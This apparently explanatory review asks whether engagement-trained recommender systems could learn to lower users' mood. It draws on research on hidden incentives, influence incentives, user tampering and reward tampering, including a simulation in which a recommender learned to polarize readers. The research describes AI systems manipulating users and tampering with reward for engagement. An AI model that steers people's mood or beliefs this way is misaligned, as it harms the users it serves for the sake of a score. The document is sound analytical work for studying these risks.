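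Kelly and Sharot's experiment comes close to testing spread, since people who had read very negative pages went on to browse more negative ones. But the researchers scored only how negative those later pages were, not whether they covered the same subjects. In their first study, a bit more than half of the variation in how negative people's pages were over five days came from stable differences between people. This suggests that something more lasting than a day's mood also affects what people browse, which could be taste, long-term low mood or both.

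### Models that include a recommender

Several published models combine a recommender with a user whose state changes, but nobody has fitted any of those described here to measurements of mood. Two of the models that come closest to including mood are about overuse. *Balancing Benefits and Risks* (Bolis, Livella and colleagues, 2025) simulates a user who learns by reinforcement through a habit system, which repeats actions that were rewarded before, and a planning system, which predicts the results of each action. Meanwhile, the recommender learns which content the user accepts. Heavy use can put the user in a state of "aftereffects", the model's closest equivalent to low mood.

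Bolis and colleagues ran 900 simulations for each combination of settings. The more weight the planning system had, the fewer users became "addicted", which they defined as failing to follow the best long-term policy. Many more users became addicted when they could not see the healthy state. The definition is very broad, since a user who simply plans badly counts as addicted.

The same group developed the model further in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026). They ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. With a recommender built to maximize engagement, most users for whom the majority of content was addictive became addicted, while users for whom little content was addictive gradually left the platform. They then added a second module, which earned a reward when users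 avoided content and a penalty when they stayed too long. This produced more balanced use, but many users eventually left the platform. Training the two modules together kept more users in a balanced pattern.

These simulations show how a recommender and a habit can reinforce each other without any long-term damage to the user's ability to plan. They are less useful for understanding sadness, because the content varies in how rewarding it is but not in its emotional tone, and the recommender learns only from what users accept or avoid and whether they stay too long. All the data are synthetic.

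Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, did use real viewing records, including about a million interactions from 10,000 volunteers. They started from an economic model in which past consumption builds up a stock S that fades with time:

S(next) = (1 − δ)S + C

Here C is current consumption and δ is the fraction of the stock that fades at each step. The equation has the same form as the one for lowness, with δ in place of r and viewing in place of the push from sad videos. Xu and colleagues found that earlier viewing at first went with a stronger response to the next video. This phase lasted an average of 6.7 minutes in one dataset and 4.9 in another before fatigue set in. But they measured the response by combining a predicted chance of a click with the share of the video watched, which can't distinguish a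 happy viewer from one who is too low to stop. They also fixed the fading rate at 0.9 instead of estimating it, so the study doesn't show how fast real users recover.

*PsyBer-Agent* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that models users' emotions explicitly. Each simulated user has an emotional satisfaction score between 0 and 1, which moves 35% of the way towards a new target after each item. The target depends on how well the item suits the user, whether it is a welcome surprise and how popular it is, but not on whether it is sad. Zhang and colleagues compared the simulated behaviour with real interaction logs, but they call the internal states computational constructs and say they have not checked them against people's measured psychological states.

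In *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation*, Jain, Pitsko and colleagues (2025) built a recommender that changes its behaviour when a user seems to have been unhappy for several days. They tested it on 1,000 simulated users over 30 days, and inferred the users' emotions from their simulated engagement. They counted high interaction with consistent viewing as happiness, and a lot of scrolling with little watching as stress. The recommender could therefore mistake someone for happy if they watched sad videos steadily for hours and liked them all.

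Other models cover only part of the loop. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026), simulated users in a happy or relaxed mood rate films higher than sad or stressed users do. *Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback* uses a mood equation much like the one for lowness, except that the push comes from getting more or fewer likes than expected. Garcia and colleagues used people's reported feelings to estimate both recovery and the push from content, but only over minutes. Their threads appeared in random order rather than being chosen by a recommender, so they could not estimate g.

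For *Dynamic Feedback Structures in Algorithmic Curation*, Hong and Zhang interviewed 18 people aged 20 to 22 about news of public crises on the Chinese platform Weibo. They used the answers to draw a diagram of feedback loops, without equations. In one loop, engagement helps the platform profile users and target them with crisis content, which leads to more engagement. Other loops counteract this one because users engage less when they lose trust in the platform, worry about speaking openly or become emotionally exhausted.

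The minimal model leaves this out, because its g stays the same however low the user gets. If exhausted users withdraw, g should fall as lowness rises, and the loop would level off sooner. But Hong and Zhang's interviewees often coped by filtering content or blocking keywords while staying on Weibo. According to the researchers, these efforts also add data to the user's profile, so trying to escape the loop can strengthen it.

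## When a recommender has an incentive to change its users

In the minimal mood model, the feed responds to a user's low mood but gains nothing by causing it. In the three-video example, the feed does gain by causing low mood, because a small loss on the opening sad video leads to longer viewing of the next two. Whether training would lead a recommender to show the sad video first for that later gain can depend on seemingly harmless details, such as how engineers choose between two versions of a model.

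### Better predictions, or more predictable users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) starts with a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The score goes up if the predictions get better, but also if the users become easier to predict. The paper uses the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for any change in a system's input data that its own behaviour causes.

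The shift can take two forms. If x is a user and y is what she clicks on, a recommender can change P(x), the mix of people who use the service. For example, a news outlet that runs inflammatory stories may drive away moderate readers. The recommender can also change P(y|x), what a given user clicks on. People who have seen a false story once tend to find it more believable the next time, and so presumably more interesting.

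A feed full of sad videos could make its average user sadder in two ways. It might drive away people who wanted to laugh and keep those who already felt low, which would lower the average without changing anyone's mood. Or the same people might stay and feel worse. Total viewing figures could look alike in both cases, and only a study that follows individuals could tell them apart.

A shift of this kind isn't necessarily bad. A collision alarm that works makes drivers brake, and so changes the data on collisions.

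### When an incentive is hidden

Krueger and colleagues use "incentive" to mean a fact about how a system is scored, not a motive. They distinguish between an incentive that exists and one that training would lead a system to act on.

| The incentive is | Meaning | Mood example |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The behaviour would raise the score | Opening with a sad video raises the watch time of the session as a whole |
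| Hidden | Training would not produce the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited data and capacity | Training counts only the seconds spent on the next video, so the feed opens with cooking |
| Revealed | Given enough data and capacity, training would produce it more often than chance | Engineers start training on the watch time of whole sessions |
| Pursued | The trained system actually does it | The feed opens with sad videos for users who arrived in an ordinary mood |

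A system might not pursue an incentive that its training reveals. Learning which videos lower a particular person's mood may be too hard, or there may be easier ways to raise the score. A well-behaved feed is therefore hard to interpret, because the same training method might produce different behaviour with more data or a larger model. So Krueger and colleagues built two tests simple enough that a system would almost certainly pursue any incentive its training revealed.

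### Two small tests

In the first test, a system repeatedly predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂. Both average 0, so the best guess for each is 0. But if the guess for y₂ is above 0.5, the next y₁ will be 0 instead of varying.

The penalty is the squared error. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Guessing 0 for both then gives an average penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. Guessing just over 0.5 for y₂ raises the average penalty for that guess to about 1.25, but the penalty for y₁ drops to zero from the next step on, so the total falls to about 1.25. The system does better by making a slightly worse prediction that makes its surroundings easier to predict.

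Ordinary training doesn't find this trick because it adjusts each guess in the direction that would have reduced the error just made. For y₂, the slope of the squared error is 2(guess − y₂), which averages 2 × guess, so training moves the guess back towards 0. The slope doesn't include the effect of the y₂ guess on the next y₁ error, which is where the trick reduces error.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which a system plays against its own previous move. It earns the following rewards:

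| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by 0.5 and raises the next round's by 1, so constant cooperation earns 0 a round and constant defection earns −0.5. The names are a little misleading, since cooperation is the behaviour that fails the test. Like the opening sad video, it gives up reward now to change the conditions of the next round. A system with a discount factor of zero should defect, and under ordinary training it almost always did.

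### Keeping the best of many copies

Engineers often train many versions of a system and keep the ones that score best. Krueger and colleagues used population-based training, in which several copies learn side by side and the best fifth replace the worst fifth at regular intervals. The method also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each copy still learned myopically, and the measure of performance stayed the same. Yet systems trained this way often failed both tests, especially when the population was large and selection was frequent.

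Large populations are more likely to contain a copy that happens to cooperate a great deal. That copy benefits from its own earlier cooperation, so it scores well and the outer loop duplicates it. This can happen without any copy learning to look ahead, because the outer loop compares the copies after the consequences of their earlier choices have arrived.

This can't be the whole explanation, because some populations failed even when selection followed every step. Krueger and colleagues suspect that the correlation between successive actions also matters. A copy that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, and is receiving the reward for that earlier choice. They found support in Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards. With no outer loop and a discount factor of zero, it still mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. A system that tends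 to repeat its actions mostly records a reward of −0.5 when it defects after defecting and 0 when it cooperates after cooperating, so cooperation can look at least as good as defection. However, they had to choose the starting conditions to get this result, and without those conditions Q-learning always learned to defect.

Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves the copies between parallel environments at every step. A copy that makes a sacrifice leaves the benefit to the next copy, and so gains no advantage in selection. In both tests this cut failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, but cooperation still reached as much as 20% with ten copies and selection at every step.

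A company arguably runs an outer loop by hand when it tries several ranking models on separate groups of users for a month and keeps the one with the most watch time. If one model happens to lower its users' mood and they watch more as a result, the company keeps that model, even if the model only ever predicted the next click. The equivalent of context swapping would be to move users between models so often that the extra watching counts towards a different model.

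### The simulated news feed

To see whether the same thing could happen in a recommender, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrived, the recommender put one type of article at the top, and the user clicked on something. Her interest in the top article's type then rose slightly, and her type's loyalty to the service changed in proportion to how much that article interested her. A small neural network learned to predict the clicks. In half the runs, an outer loop compared 20 copies every ten steps and replaced the least accurate with the most accurate.

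With selection, accuracy rose faster, and who used the service and what they liked also changed faster. Interests ended up further from where they began. Within a few hundred steps, the audience had typically collapsed to a single type of user. At the same level of accuracy, selection produced more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. This suggests that only fairly good predictors can exploit this kind of incentive.

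Context swapping made no significant difference here to the shift under selection, and without selection it mainly hindered learning. Krueger and colleagues point out that the parallel audiences grow different over time, so what a copy learns from one may be wrong for the next. Real groups of users could diverge in the same way.

The simulated users were designed to change, so even the ordinary recommender changed them, and the finding is only that selection made the change larger. This finding also held only when the mix of users changed faster than their interests did, by a factor of ten in the main settings. Mood probably changes faster than the mix of users, since it can change in an evening while an audience takes weeks to turn over. The simulation is therefore better evidence about audiences and tastes than about mood.

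### A user whose state sets the value of what she sees

Accuracy is a measure of the recommender's success, and it leaves open whether the user likes what has happened to her. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put her own evaluations into the model. Besides an external state s, it has a cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects how she values an outcome, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action a can change both:

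(s, θ) → (s′, θ′), with probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The reward function R_θ depends on θ, so the same video can have a different value to her on a good day than on a bad one. Carroll and colleagues doubt that passing states, such as having just eaten, should count as changes in what a person wants. But they note that methods for learning preferences from behaviour generally can't distinguish passing states from changes in preference. A feed that learns from dwell time has the same difficulty distinguishing a bad evening from a change in what she wants.

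A recommender trained by reinforcement learning on engagement maximizes, in effect, the sum

R_θ₀ + R_θ₁ + R_θ₂ + …

How much a user clicks or lingers depends on her state at that moment. One way for a recommender to increase the total over time is to move her into a state in which she clicks or lingers more.

To tell whether a system has influenced a user, we need to know how she would have changed without its actions. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with an *inaction policy*, which always does nothing. A policy influences the user if it produces a different probability distribution over her sequence of cognitive states than the inaction policy does. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best for it influences her. This definition also covers influence that is a side effect, whereas narrower definitions based on causal diagrams require the change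 in the user to help the system reach its objective.

It isn't obvious what inaction means for a feed. It could be a blank screen, posts in chronological order, or whatever the person would have done instead of opening the app. Compared with a blank screen, almost any feed would change someone's mood for an evening. Carroll and colleagues accept that the baseline is hard to define in practice.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

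In their main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and values seeing one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, who values the next one at +100. If the system then does nothing for a step, he returns to his old self. Showing him conspiracy theories at every one of H steps is worth

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

In a companion example with the same mathematical structure, leaving the original person alone is worth 10 per step, which gives the following totals.

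| Number of steps | Always influence | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |

From three steps on, the best policy turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one, although he would have wanted at the start for the system never to do this.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for deterministic models with finitely many states and two cognitive states, in which one action permanently moves the user from the first cognitive state to the second. If the best long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best without it by more than some ε > 0, then maximizing the sum of rewards creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough. This is because changing the user causes a one-time loss of reward, while the advantage grows by roughly ε with every further step and eventually outweighs a loss of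 any size.

A low mood lifts, which breaks one condition of the theorem. Bob's new belief also breaks that condition, but the recommender still benefits from influencing him because the videos that keep him a believer are also the ones he now values most. Similarly, once the user in the three-video example is low, sad videos both keep her watching longest and keep her mood low, so the recommender gives up no watch time by maintaining that mood.

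The recommender can have this incentive even if she still prefers cheerful videos when she is low. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person values inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before being influenced, and at 25 and 20 afterwards, so they prefer inaction in both states. Over ten steps, inaction earns 50. Influencing the person for nine steps and stopping at the tenth earns 0 on the first step, 160 over the next eight and 25 on the last, for a total of 185. If low mood made people watch everything for longer, a long-horizon recommender could gain from lowering their mood, even if they always watched cheerful videos for longer than sad ones.

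Bob ends up satisfied, but the mathematics can't settle whether that makes the feed's influence acceptable. In the companion example, Diana is on the couch and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to bother her, but she is glad once it has got her moving. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy feed, although the numbers are the same in both examples. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for such cases and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Firullo's objection that engagement is a poor proxy for happiness also applies to a sad feed.

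### Longer horizons can help or harm

Researchers have disagreed about whether shorter horizons make influence less likely. Carroll and colleagues reconcile them by separating three effects of horizon length:

- **What the system can learn to do.** If it takes 20 videos to change someone's mood, training over ten-video episodes can't discover the complete strategy.
- **Whether influence pays.** A longer horizon leaves more time to recover an initial loss, as with Bob.
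- **Whether later costs count.** A short horizon leaves out any harm to engagement that comes afterwards.

Because of the last effect, a short horizon is sometimes worse. A misleading headline gets a click now, but the disappointed reader trusts the service less and clicks less afterward. A recommender with a horizon of one step picks clickbait for every user who still trusts it, while one with a longer horizon avoids clickbait. Carroll and colleagues report that this was among YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They also warn that a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait might be long enough for a system to learn to addict people.

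Lengthening the horizon can first make influence the better choice and then make it the worse one. In one of the paper's constructed examples, influence yields a reward of −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while leaving the user alone yields 1 per step. Influence is better for horizons of 6 to 15 steps and worse for shorter or longer ones. Lowering a user's mood might follow a similar pattern if it kept her scrolling for a couple of weeks until she grew sick of the app and deleted it.

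How quickly the effect wears off matters too. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, works this out for an AI adviser whose user can come to rely on it. An answer that builds reliance costs some approval now, c, and closes a fraction η of the remaining gap to full reliance. Each unit of reliance adds α to approval in every later round, and a fraction δ of the reliance fades each round. Building reliance pays only if the discount factor is above

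c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

With Oberman's values of c = 0.1, α = 1 and η = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.91 if reliance never fades. If 10% or more of it fades each round, the threshold reaches 1 and no amount of patience makes fostering reliance worthwhile. Quick recovery from a low mood could protect users in the same way, provided that the system has to keep giving something up to renew the mood, as Oberman's adviser does.

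Resetting the adviser's influence soon enough also removes the incentive. If influence doesn't fade within a session and the discount factor is 0.95, the best adviser never builds reliance when its influence resets to zero after 15 rounds, but does when it resets after 16. Such a reset doesn't limit how much influence is possible within a session. A night's sleep may reset a mood, but an evening on a video app can contain hundreds of videos, and in the three-video example the recommender had recovered its loss by the second video.

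### What "keep it myopic" secures

A fully myopic policy never gives up engagement now to change the user, so it won't choose influence in the example where both versions of the person prefer inaction.

A recommender with no incentive to change its users will still choose clickbait, and still show sad videos to someone who arrives in a low mood. Krueger and colleagues distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They often favour the first, because people also change for good reasons, such as hearing a sound argument. But the lack of an incentive may do little to help someone caught in a spiral of sad content, since the loop can run without one.

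It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Suppose a recommender picks one video at a time, always the one with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. Suppose also that the feed already shows sad videos to people who linger on them. In the records, three-video sessions that happened to open with a sad video lasted 20 + 50 + 50 = 120 seconds, while those that opened with a cooking video lasted 90. After retraining on those records, the model ranks the sad video first, even though it does no planning.

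Carroll and colleagues show that this results from repeated retraining. Each retraining estimates the long-term results of the current policy, and the new ranking then selects whatever has the best estimates. Repeating these two steps is a standard way to solve a reinforcement learning problem, and with accurate enough estimates it converges on the policy with the best long-term results. Real estimates are noisy, tastes change in the meantime, and platforms filter and reorder the recommendations, so actual systems may remain far from that policy.

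Such training targets are in use. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a reward for Pinterest's recommendations that includes a discounted sum of engagement later in the session. Because the reward can already include later engagement, a discount factor of zero in the ranking code is weak evidence that a recommender is myopic. An auditor would also need to know what the model learns to predict and which results the company uses to decide whether to keep it.

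## User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that any recommender that uses reinforcement learning to increase engagement could learn to change its users, because changed users may engage more. They call this *user tampering*. They support the argument with a causal diagram and a simulation in which a recommender learned to polarize news readers.

### From clicks to changing the user

The argument has six steps:

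1. The platform judges a recommendation at least partly by what the user visibly does, such as clicking, liking or watching.
2. It uses reinforcement learning so that the recommender takes account of how a recommendation now affects reward later.
3. This requires a record of how the user responded to recent recommendations.
4. Her responses depend on preferences, opinions and interests that the record does not contain.
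5. Recommendations affect those preferences, opinions and interests, because what people read and watch influences them.
6. A recommendation can therefore affect later reward by changing the user. If some change raises that reward, a capable enough system can learn to cause it.

Alice and Bob, the two students with identical click records, illustrate the fourth step. Kasirzadeh and Evans think the first two steps are nearly fixed in practice. Commercial platforms want engagement, and they would have little reason to use reinforcement learning if they ignored later reward.

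The paper represents the hidden part of the user as θ and says little about its form, except that θ may depend on its whole history. It doesn't mention mood, but mood fits this description. In a variant where the reward also counts time spent on an article, the paper adds a second hidden variable for how the user responds, and mood would probably belong in that variable.

### The path through the user

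*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses *causal influence diagrams* to work out what a system could benefit from controlling. Squares represent the system's decisions, diamonds its reward, and circles everything else. Arrows run from cause to effect, except those into a square, which show the information available for that decision.

For a recommender, let A_x be the recommendation at step x, S_x the recorded state and R_x the reward for that recommendation. Two of the paths from recommendation to reward are

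A_x → S_{x+1} → R_x

A_x → θ_{x+1} → S_{x+2} → R_{x+1}

In the first path, the intended one, the system shows the user something she likes and records a click. In the second, the recommendation changes the user, which affects how she responds to the next recommendation and therefore the next reward.

The second path makes possible what Everitt and colleagues call an *instrumental control incentive* on θ. Suppose a recommendation could change the user's state without doing anything else. The incentive exists if that change alone would make a difference to the reward. Formally, let U be the total reward, X the user's state and d some other recommendation. U_{X_d} is the reward if everything goes on as usual, except that X takes the value it would have had after d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, in some situation and under every best policy,

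E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

In the three-video example, suppose the recommender shows a cooking video and then a sad one, and a user in an ordinary mood watches the sad one for 20 seconds. If she instead had the low mood that a sad opening video would have caused, and everything else stayed the same, she would watch it for 50 seconds. The comparison isolates the extra 30 seconds, which come only from the change in her mood.

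Everitt and colleagues prove that a control incentive on a variable X is possible exactly when the diagram has a path from the decision through X to the reward. If a feed lowered people's mood as a side effect, but mood made no difference to the reward, there would be no control incentive on mood. In their example of a recommender, they suggest that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the system might gain by showing posts that stir strong feelings.

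A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive *can* exist. The arrow from mood to watch time would be there even if low mood made people close the app, and the diagram can't show how strong an incentive is. Kasirzadeh and Evans respect this limit in their main argument, but in an appendix they infer from the arrows that a recommender has an incentive to change users at nearly every step, which doesn't follow. Their conclusion that tampering is "almost unavoidably learnable" also requires the "if" in step six to be true. That condition may well hold for some change in some users, given how many ways people can change, but it could still be false for low mood.

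### Learnable and exploited

In one of their two definitions, Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* if the recommender has an "instrumental goal" to affect θ at some step. Despite the name, an instrumental goal requires only that the recommender can change θ in some direction and that the change would raise its expected reward.

A recommender *exploits* user tampering if there is at least one state s in which

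π(s) ≠ π′(s)

Here π is the policy that training produced, and π′ is the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations could not change the user. The distinction roughly matches the one Krueger and colleagues draw between an incentive that training reveals and one that the system pursues.

The second definition seems too broad. For example, a user of a myopic recommender watches an opening sad video for 20 seconds, which shows that she arrived in an ordinary mood. The video lowers her mood, so the best next choice is another sad video, which she would watch for 50 seconds, compared with 30 for a cooking video. In the imaginary world, her mood is still ordinary, so the best choice is the cooking video, which she would watch for 30 seconds, compared with 20 for a sad one. Because the two policies differ, the myopic recommender counts as exploiting tampering, although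 it never gives up watch time to change a user. A narrower test would require the recommender to accept less engagement now in order to change the user. The simulated recommender meets that test too.

### Why remedies for reward tampering don't carry over

Researchers had already studied a similar problem, in which a system interferes with its own reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a small grid in which a program should collect diamonds but not rocks. Some squares control the reward for each. The best policy for a standard learner is to step on those squares until both rocks and diamonds earn points, then collect everything.

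They also mention a hypothesis by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes. If he is right, they write, present-day systems already tamper with their reward process.

Kasirzadeh and Evans instead treat the user as part of the system's environment. The formula that turns a like into a number stays the same, but the user's likelihood of pressing the like button changes. They call this *transition* tampering, named after the transition function, which depends partly on the user.

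One remedy is to have the system judge all future outcomes by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by altering the function. This doesn't remove the incentive to lower the user's mood, because the function stays the same when the mood changes. A feed that earns one point per second of viewing still earns at that rate after the mood drops, so the sad opening is still worth 105.5 points and the cooking videos 81.3.

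Another remedy uses the reward function that would have resulted if the system had followed a fixed, safe policy. It fails for the same reason, since nobody has tampered with the function. Kasirzadeh and Evans trace both failures to an assumption called privacy, which requires that whatever is being protected not directly affect the state. A user's preferences do affect the state, by step four. A record that didn't depend on her preferences would be useless for choosing what to show her.

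One could instead treat the user herself as the reward function, as Carroll and colleagues do. The remedy for tampering would then be to judge every later video by the values she had at the start, but this can preserve values that were already harmful to her. In one of their examples, a therapy chatbot trained on Charlie's initial preferences keeps encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that he endorsed when he began. Someone who already felt low when they started using a video app could be in a similar position.

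Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that a recommender built entirely with reinforcement learning is either unsafe or almost certainly unviable as a business, because safety would require a measure of success that doesn't depend on observed engagement. This conclusion may be too pessimistic. *Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would have made with their original opinions. This removes the incentive to change those opinions but still favours content the user likes. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) applies the same kind of causal diagram to parts of the world that a system should have no incentive to control.

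### Thirty articles and five readers

For the simulation, Kasirzadeh and Evans had a recommender choose 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It earned one point per click, with a discount factor of 0.999. Each of the five types of user had a starting chance of clicking on an article from each source.

| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
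|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Whenever a left-wing user saw a right-wing article, her chance of clicking on left-wing articles rose by between 1% and 10%, or 5.5% on average. Left-wing articles had the same effect on right-wing users' chance of clicking on right-wing ones. Neither chance could rise above 0.75. Centrist users' chances of clicking did not change, whatever they saw.

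The recommender could get more clicks from a user on the strong left by showing her right-wing articles first. If it knew her politics and showed her 30 left-wing articles, it would get 12 clicks on average. If it started with 11 right-wing articles, it would get only about 1 click from those, but her chance of clicking on a left-wing article would rise from 0.40 to about 0.72. The other 19 articles, all left-wing, would then bring in about 13.7 clicks, for a total of 14.8.

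The recommender did not know who the user was. It saw only six counts: how many articles from each source it had shown, and how many of those the user had clicked. It learned by Q-learning, with a separate estimate for each choice in each state. After training, Kasirzadeh and Evans ran it 10,000 times with each type of user. With the four partisan types, its choices fell into three phases:

- **Profile.** For roughly the first quarter of the articles, it showed centrist articles and ones from the user's own side, and the clicks revealed the user's leaning.
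- **Polarize.** For roughly the second quarter, it showed mostly articles from the opposing side, although few of them got clicks.
- **Satisfy.** For the second half, it showed mostly articles from the user's own side, which now got more clicks than they would have at the start.

The recommender skipped the polarizing phase for the centrist and showed articles from the three sources in proportion to the centrist's initial preferences. This is evidence that the polarizing phase depends on its effect, because the same trained policy left it out where it would have achieved nothing. The same three phases also appeared with four partisan types that were not included in the recommender's training.

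Kasirzadeh and Evans chose plain Q-learning because it provably converges to the best policy, although a large platform would need the deep-learning version. Convergence is guaranteed only if the recorded state contains everything relevant to what happens next. That condition contradicts their own fourth step, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply. The centrist's feed wasn't limited to centrist articles, as it would have been if the recommender had identified the centrist, which suggests that the policy did fall somewhat short of the best one.

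### What the simulation can support

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into their simulation. They drew on research in which exposure to opposing views made people more partisan, but they say they were not trying to simulate polarization accurately. Their simulation showed that a standard algorithm found and used such an effect without being instructed to look for it. It did not measure how often real recommendations have effects of this kind, or how large they are.

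The tampering also gained few extra clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a simple policy that showed random articles for the first third of the run and then stuck to the source with the best click rate so far, and the two got similar totals. They find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the harmful policy even though a safer one did about as well. But it also weakens their claim that safety is commercially unviable, since in this simulation the safer policy would have lost a platform very few clicks. The simple policy wasn't entirely harmless either. Its ten random articles include about three from the opposing side, enough to raise a partisan's clicking on her own side by nearly a fifth.

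The trained recommender in the simulation had no plan to tamper with users, although the word "tampering" can suggest one. It amounted to a table of expected clicks, with no entry for politics or people. Early right-wing articles scored well in some rows because more clicks had followed them. *Recommended Selves* (2026) describes a body of work that treats manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities and steers them towards the manipulator's ends, but nothing in the simulation had ends in that sense.

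Tampering also does not have to be harmful. In another of Kasirzadeh and Evans's examples, posts about a certain singer get unusually high engagement, so a recommender shows them to people with no interest in her until some become fans. Under their definitions, this is tampering just as much as polarization is.

No independent replication of the simulation seems to have appeared. The code and a trained recommender are public, but rerunning them would test only whether the code gives the same output. Reused code can also carry over mistakes. In *Open Artifacts, Closed Research*, Gavornik, Marcincinova and Havrila (2026) traced errors through five follow-up papers on recommender systems that had reused code and evaluation methods. The papers agreed partly because they shared the same mistakes. An independent replication would rebuild the simulation from its description. It could also train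 a second recommender on users who cannot change, the comparison that the definition of exploitation requires.

### With mood in place of politics

For the argument to work with mood as the hidden variable, several things would have to be true.

- **Sad videos lower mood, and the effect lasts long enough.** Simulated users never became less partisan. If a tenth of the strong-left user's extra interest had faded with each left-wing article she saw, no opening run of right-wing articles would have paid for itself.
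- **Low mood increases later engagement by more than it costs to cause.** If feeling low makes people put the phone down, the recommender has a reason to avoid lowering their mood.
- **The training counts that later engagement.** *RecoMind* (2025) describes a recommender that uses reinforcement learning to maximize total reward within a session, which ends when the user leaves. It could gain from a mood that keeps her watching tonight, but not from one that only brings her back tomorrow.
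- **The training data contain the pattern.** *RecoMind* uses a simulator of user feedback. If the simulated users have no moods, there is nothing about mood to discover.
- **The record reveals enough about the user.** The simulated recommender had to tell left from right before it could polarize anyone. If sad videos affect most people in the same way, a recommender could skip the profiling. If they affect only a few, it would have to find those few from their viewing.

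The fourth condition could easily fail in research, too. *Towards Validating Long-Term User Feedbacks in Interactive Recommendation Systems* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) compared reinforcement learning with a simple model that always picked the item with the highest immediate reward, using datasets of user reviews that are often used to test such systems. The simple model consistently earned more total reward, and giving more weight to long-term reward made recommendations worse. The study found that users' feedback had little long-term effect in these datasets, so a recommender trained on them would have had little chance to learn tampering of any kind. However, review datasets are a poor representation of how people use a feed over an evening of scrolling.

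There is some field evidence for a related part of the loop. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign for a social cause. The campaign changed users' behaviour, the recommender learned from the change, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The campaign rather than the recommender caused the initial change, so this was not user tampering. But it suggests how a user's behaviour during a bad week could keep affecting their recommendations after they feel better.

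Tampering with mood might also be harder to spot than tampering with political views. The simulated recommender's tampering was visible because it switched sides halfway through. It switched because the articles that polarized a user were not the ones she then clicked on. A sad video, however, could both lower someone's mood and be what she then watches for longest. The recommender would then show sad videos throughout, and a myopic recommender would do the same for someone who was already low. A switch would be visible if low mood made people watch everything for longer. The feed might then open with sad videos, move on to whatever the user liked best, and return to sad ones as her mood recovered.

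## Whether low mood pays under retention-optimizing recommenders

Several companies have published how they train recommenders to count what users do later. A recommender would need this kind of training to learn to tamper with mood. The papers report how far into the future the systems count user behavior, and from that we can calculate when a user's low mood would raise a system's score.

### Planning ahead, or adding a long-term signal

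YouTube had tested reinforcement learning on its home page by 2019. The existing ranker predicted a user's immediate engagement with a video. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) reports that the engineers kept the same input data and network structure but trained the new version to predict total engagement over a longer period, up to an undisclosed number of days.

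In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) trained a policy for Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, with a direct reward for shortening the time between a user's sessions. For each request, the policy sets eight weights on predictions such as watch time, likes and comments, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted scores. Although the policy doesn't pick videos directly, changing the weights can still bring sad videos forward. In the earlier example of a sad post and a cooking post, the sad one ranks first only if dwelling has a weight above about 0.36.

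Planning across sessions brought users back slightly sooner. In a simulator built from public viewing data, users returned after an average of 2.00 days under a basic version of the policy that counted only the next gap between sessions, and after 1.96 days under a version that also counted later gaps.

*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a later system that YouTube launched on the page where videos play and then on the home page and Shorts. The system scores a video partly by its *lift*, the future reward expected if the user clicks on it minus the future reward expected if she leaves the page. The main reward is her satisfaction with the videos she watches, so a low mood would benefit the system only if it raised that measure.

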